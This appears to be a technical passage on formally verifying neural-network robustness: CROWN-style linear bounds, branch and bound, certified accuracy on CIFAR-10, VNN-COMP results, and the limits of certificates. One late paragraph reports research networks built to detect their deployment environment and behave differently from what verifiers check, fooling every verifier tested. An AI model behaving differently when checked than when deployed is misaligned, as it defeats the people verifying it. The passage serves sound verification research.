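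The verifier starts from the margin between the correct class and one wrong class and works backwards through the layers. It replaces each ReLU with its lower line if the ReLU enters with a positive coefficient and with its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The result is a linear function A·x + c that is never larger than the margin anywhere in the box. Its lowest value within ε of x is

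$$A\cdot x+c-\varepsilon\|A\|_q ,$$

with q = 1 for l∞ perturbations. If this is positive for every wrong class, no adversarial example exists. The formula resembles the gradient's prediction, but it is a guaranteed bound.

The earlier network with two ReLUs, f(x) = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3 max(0, x₁ − x₂) − 1.5, shows how much this can improve on a single region. At x = (1, 0.8) the region radius is 0.10, while the nearest adversarial example is 0.25 away. For ε = 0.20, the first ReLU stays on and the input to the second lies between −0.2 and 0.6. With a lower line of slope α for the second ReLU,

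$$f(x)\;\ge\;(x_1+x_2)+3\alpha(x_1-x_2)-1.5 .$$

| Slope α | Lower bound on f for ε = 0.20 | Largest ε that the bound certifies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.10 | 0.15 |
| 1/3 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| u/(u − l), here 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.16 |
| 1 | −0.30 | 0.15 |

The slope α = 1 treats the ReLU as always on, so it gives the same prediction as the gradient. With α = 1/3 the bound is exact and certifies perturbations 2.5 times as large as the region radius. The slope that makes the lines parallel is much worse here. α-CROWN, part of the verifier α,β-CROWN, therefore uses gradient ascent to find good slopes.

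### How the errors grow with depth

In a deep network, loose bounds on one layer make the bounds on later layers looser. Take the ReLU with z between −1 and 2 again, and suppose a neuron in the next layer receives w = max(0, z) − z. This equals max(0, −z), so w is never negative and the next ReLU never switches. But the two parallel lines give only

$$-\tfrac13 z\;\le\;w\;\le\;\tfrac23-\tfrac13 z ,$$

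so the verifier concludes that w lies between −2/3 and 1. It now treats the next ReLU as unstable and replaces it with lines as well, which adds an error of up to 0.4. The largest gap between the upper line and the ReLU is −lu/(u − l), so an interval twice as wide has a gap twice as large.

Interval arithmetic is worse because it ignores that neurons share inputs. The earlier tent function, 2 max(0, x) − 4 max(0, x − 1/2), maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself. Interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 after one application and −2,046 to 1,024 after ten. The parallel lines happen to give exactly 0 to 1 every time, so how fast the errors grow depends on the method as well as the network.

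*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compared the distances certified by several relaxations with the exact distances on small MNIST networks. In the l∞ norm, the best certified distance was less than half the exact one, and the gap was larger for deeper networks.

### Splitting the ReLUs that matter

Branch and bound combines linear bounds with exact search. If the bound for the whole box does not prove the margin positive, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and considers z ≥ 0 and z ≤ 0 separately. In the example with w, this removes the error completely, since w is 0 in one half and −z in the other. The verifier discards every part of the box where it can prove the margin positive and splits the rest again. If it had to split all unstable ReLUs, each remaining part would have a single activation pattern, and a linear program could check it exactly.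 Usually most parts need far fewer splits.

The method also has to use the information from each split. Where z ≥ 0, subtracting βz from the margin for any β ≥ 0 cannot increase it, so a lower bound on the result is also a lower bound on the margin. α,β-CROWN chooses β to make this bound as high as possible, and runs these calculations on graphics processors. It also adds linear constraints that tighten the relaxation, and for smaller networks it can use a mixed-integer program.

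A verifier's running time depends on how a network represents its function as well as on the function itself. The competition includes networks modified by a tool called ReluSplitter, which makes stable ReLUs unstable without changing the network's outputs. For instance, a ReLU that is always on passes on z, and for any constant c,

$$z=\max(0,\,z-c)-\max(0,\,c-z)+c .$$

If z can be above or below c, this replaces one stable ReLU with two unstable ones. The network has the same adversarial examples as before but is harder to verify.

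### Certified accuracy and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10

Some of the best recent certified accuracies come from convolutional networks that Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition and that Ladner and colleagues' report describes as state of the art. α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds for each of the 10,000 test images. The last column also counts the images on which α,β-CROWN ran out of time, so it gives an upper bound on each network's true robustness.

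| Perturbation | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Certified plus timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | seven layers | 83.54% | 66.04% | 72.62% |
| 2/255 | seven layers, wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 74.61% |
| 8/255 | seven layers | 57.19% | 35.49% | 36.83% |
| 8/255 | seven layers, wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 35.92% |

At 2/255, the wide network has lower certified accuracy but may be more robust, because the verifier timed out on 14% of its images.

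At 8/255, the best robust accuracy given earlier was 71.07%, which is 35.6 percentage points above the best certified accuracy in the table. It was for a wide residual network with 93.27% ordinary accuracy. At 2/255, the same network should have a robust accuracy between 71.07% and 93.27%, because every perturbation allowed at 2/255 is also allowed at 8/255.

Most of the difference at 8/255 comes from comparing two different networks, so it does not measure how loose the proofs are. For the seven-layer network, unfinished proofs account for at most 1.34 points. Certified training produced a network that is easy to verify but misclassifies 43% of unaltered images, so its certified accuracy could not exceed 57% even with a perfect verifier.

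The residual network's true robustness could also be below 71.07%, and a certified accuracy for the seven-layer network cannot show by how much. Distinguishing loose proofs from weak attacks requires both certified accuracy and accuracy under attack for the same network.

Certified accuracy has risen. At 2/255, it has gone from 52.0%, for the best network in Croce and colleagues' table, to 66.04% now. At 8/255, it has gone from 22.4%, for the residual network verified by mixed-integer programming, to 35.49%.

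### Residual networks in the verification competitions

The competitions in 2025 and 2026 both included residual networks with eight blocks. Two of the networks were for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small images, and one was for TinyImageNet, which has 200. The larger CIFAR-100 network has 19 convolutional layers and is almost a standard ResNet-18. Verifiers had 100 seconds per image.

α,β-CROWN won both years. In the 2025 ranking by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NeuralSAT and PyRAT came next. In 2026, second place went to vibecheck, which its developers built with an AI coding assistant in two months, and PyRAT was third again. Five of the seven ranked tools entered the CIFAR-100 benchmark in 2025, and ten of thirteen did so in 2026.

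The overall ranking gives little information about residual networks in particular, because it combines scores from more than twenty benchmarks, many of which use small fully connected networks. Solving a large share of the residual benchmarks would not mean high certified accuracy either, because their organisers removed images that a basic version of CROWN could already verify, and kept some with known adversarial examples (about 18% for CIFAR-100) to catch false proofs.

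These networks were also trained with CROWN's bounds, which makes them easier to verify. Success on them therefore does not show that a verifier could handle a normally trained ResNet-56 at 8/255, the network Dou and colleagues attacked.

### What a valid certificate leaves out

A certificate applies to one image, one norm and one perturbation size. If no l∞ perturbation of 8/255 changes the label of a CIFAR-10 image, then no l2 perturbation of length 0.031 does either. But a slightly longer l2 perturbation can fall outside the certified box if it changes only one coordinate. Other changes, such as a shifted camera, need their own certificates. A competition benchmark for indoor robots covers camera movements, but some are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre.

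A certificate also gives no guarantee for perturbations even slightly larger than the size it covers. In an MNIST network with certified training at ε = 0.1, the number of ReLUs that the mixed-integer verifier could not prove stable rose sharply once perturbations exceeded 0.102. This suggests that training had adapted the network closely to the perturbation size it was tested on, though it does not show that adversarial examples appear above 0.102.

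Certified accuracy on 10,000 test images is a good estimate for new images of the same kind, with a standard error of about half a percentage point, but it does not certify any particular new image. Running the verifier on that image can prove that the predicted label is stable, but if the correct label is unknown, the predicted label may still be wrong.

The proofs also may not fully apply to a deployed network, because they usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, while a computer rounds after almost every operation. With standard 32-bit numbers, (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0 because 10⁸ + 1 rounds to 10⁸, but (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1 gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add the same numbers in different orders, so one network can compute slightly different functions on different machines.

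Rounding also affects the verifier's own calculations. Song and colleagues point out that working backwards through many layers amplifies numerical errors, and a margin just below zero can then appear positive. Careful rounding can prevent this, but it doesn't guarantee that the proof holds for the deployed network. A verifier can correctly bound the exact real-valued output and still fail to bound the output that a particular machine computes, a distinction Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) make in *No Soundness in the Real World*.

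Researchers have built networks that detect details of their environment, such as the order or precision of the arithmetic, and behave differently once deployed. These networks misled every verifier the researchers tested. Such a network has to be designed on purpose, so the result does not imply that ordinary certificates with comfortable margins are wrong. The result matters most when the network comes from an untrusted source.

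The 2026 competition changed its rules because of a related problem. Earlier editions accepted adversarial examples that slightly violated the constraints, so one tool could prove an image robust while another received credit for such an example. Now the perturbed input must satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organisers compute its output with one fixed version of the software. If the output misses the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the example does not count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that examples extremely close to the decision boundary may still be valid on one system and not on another.
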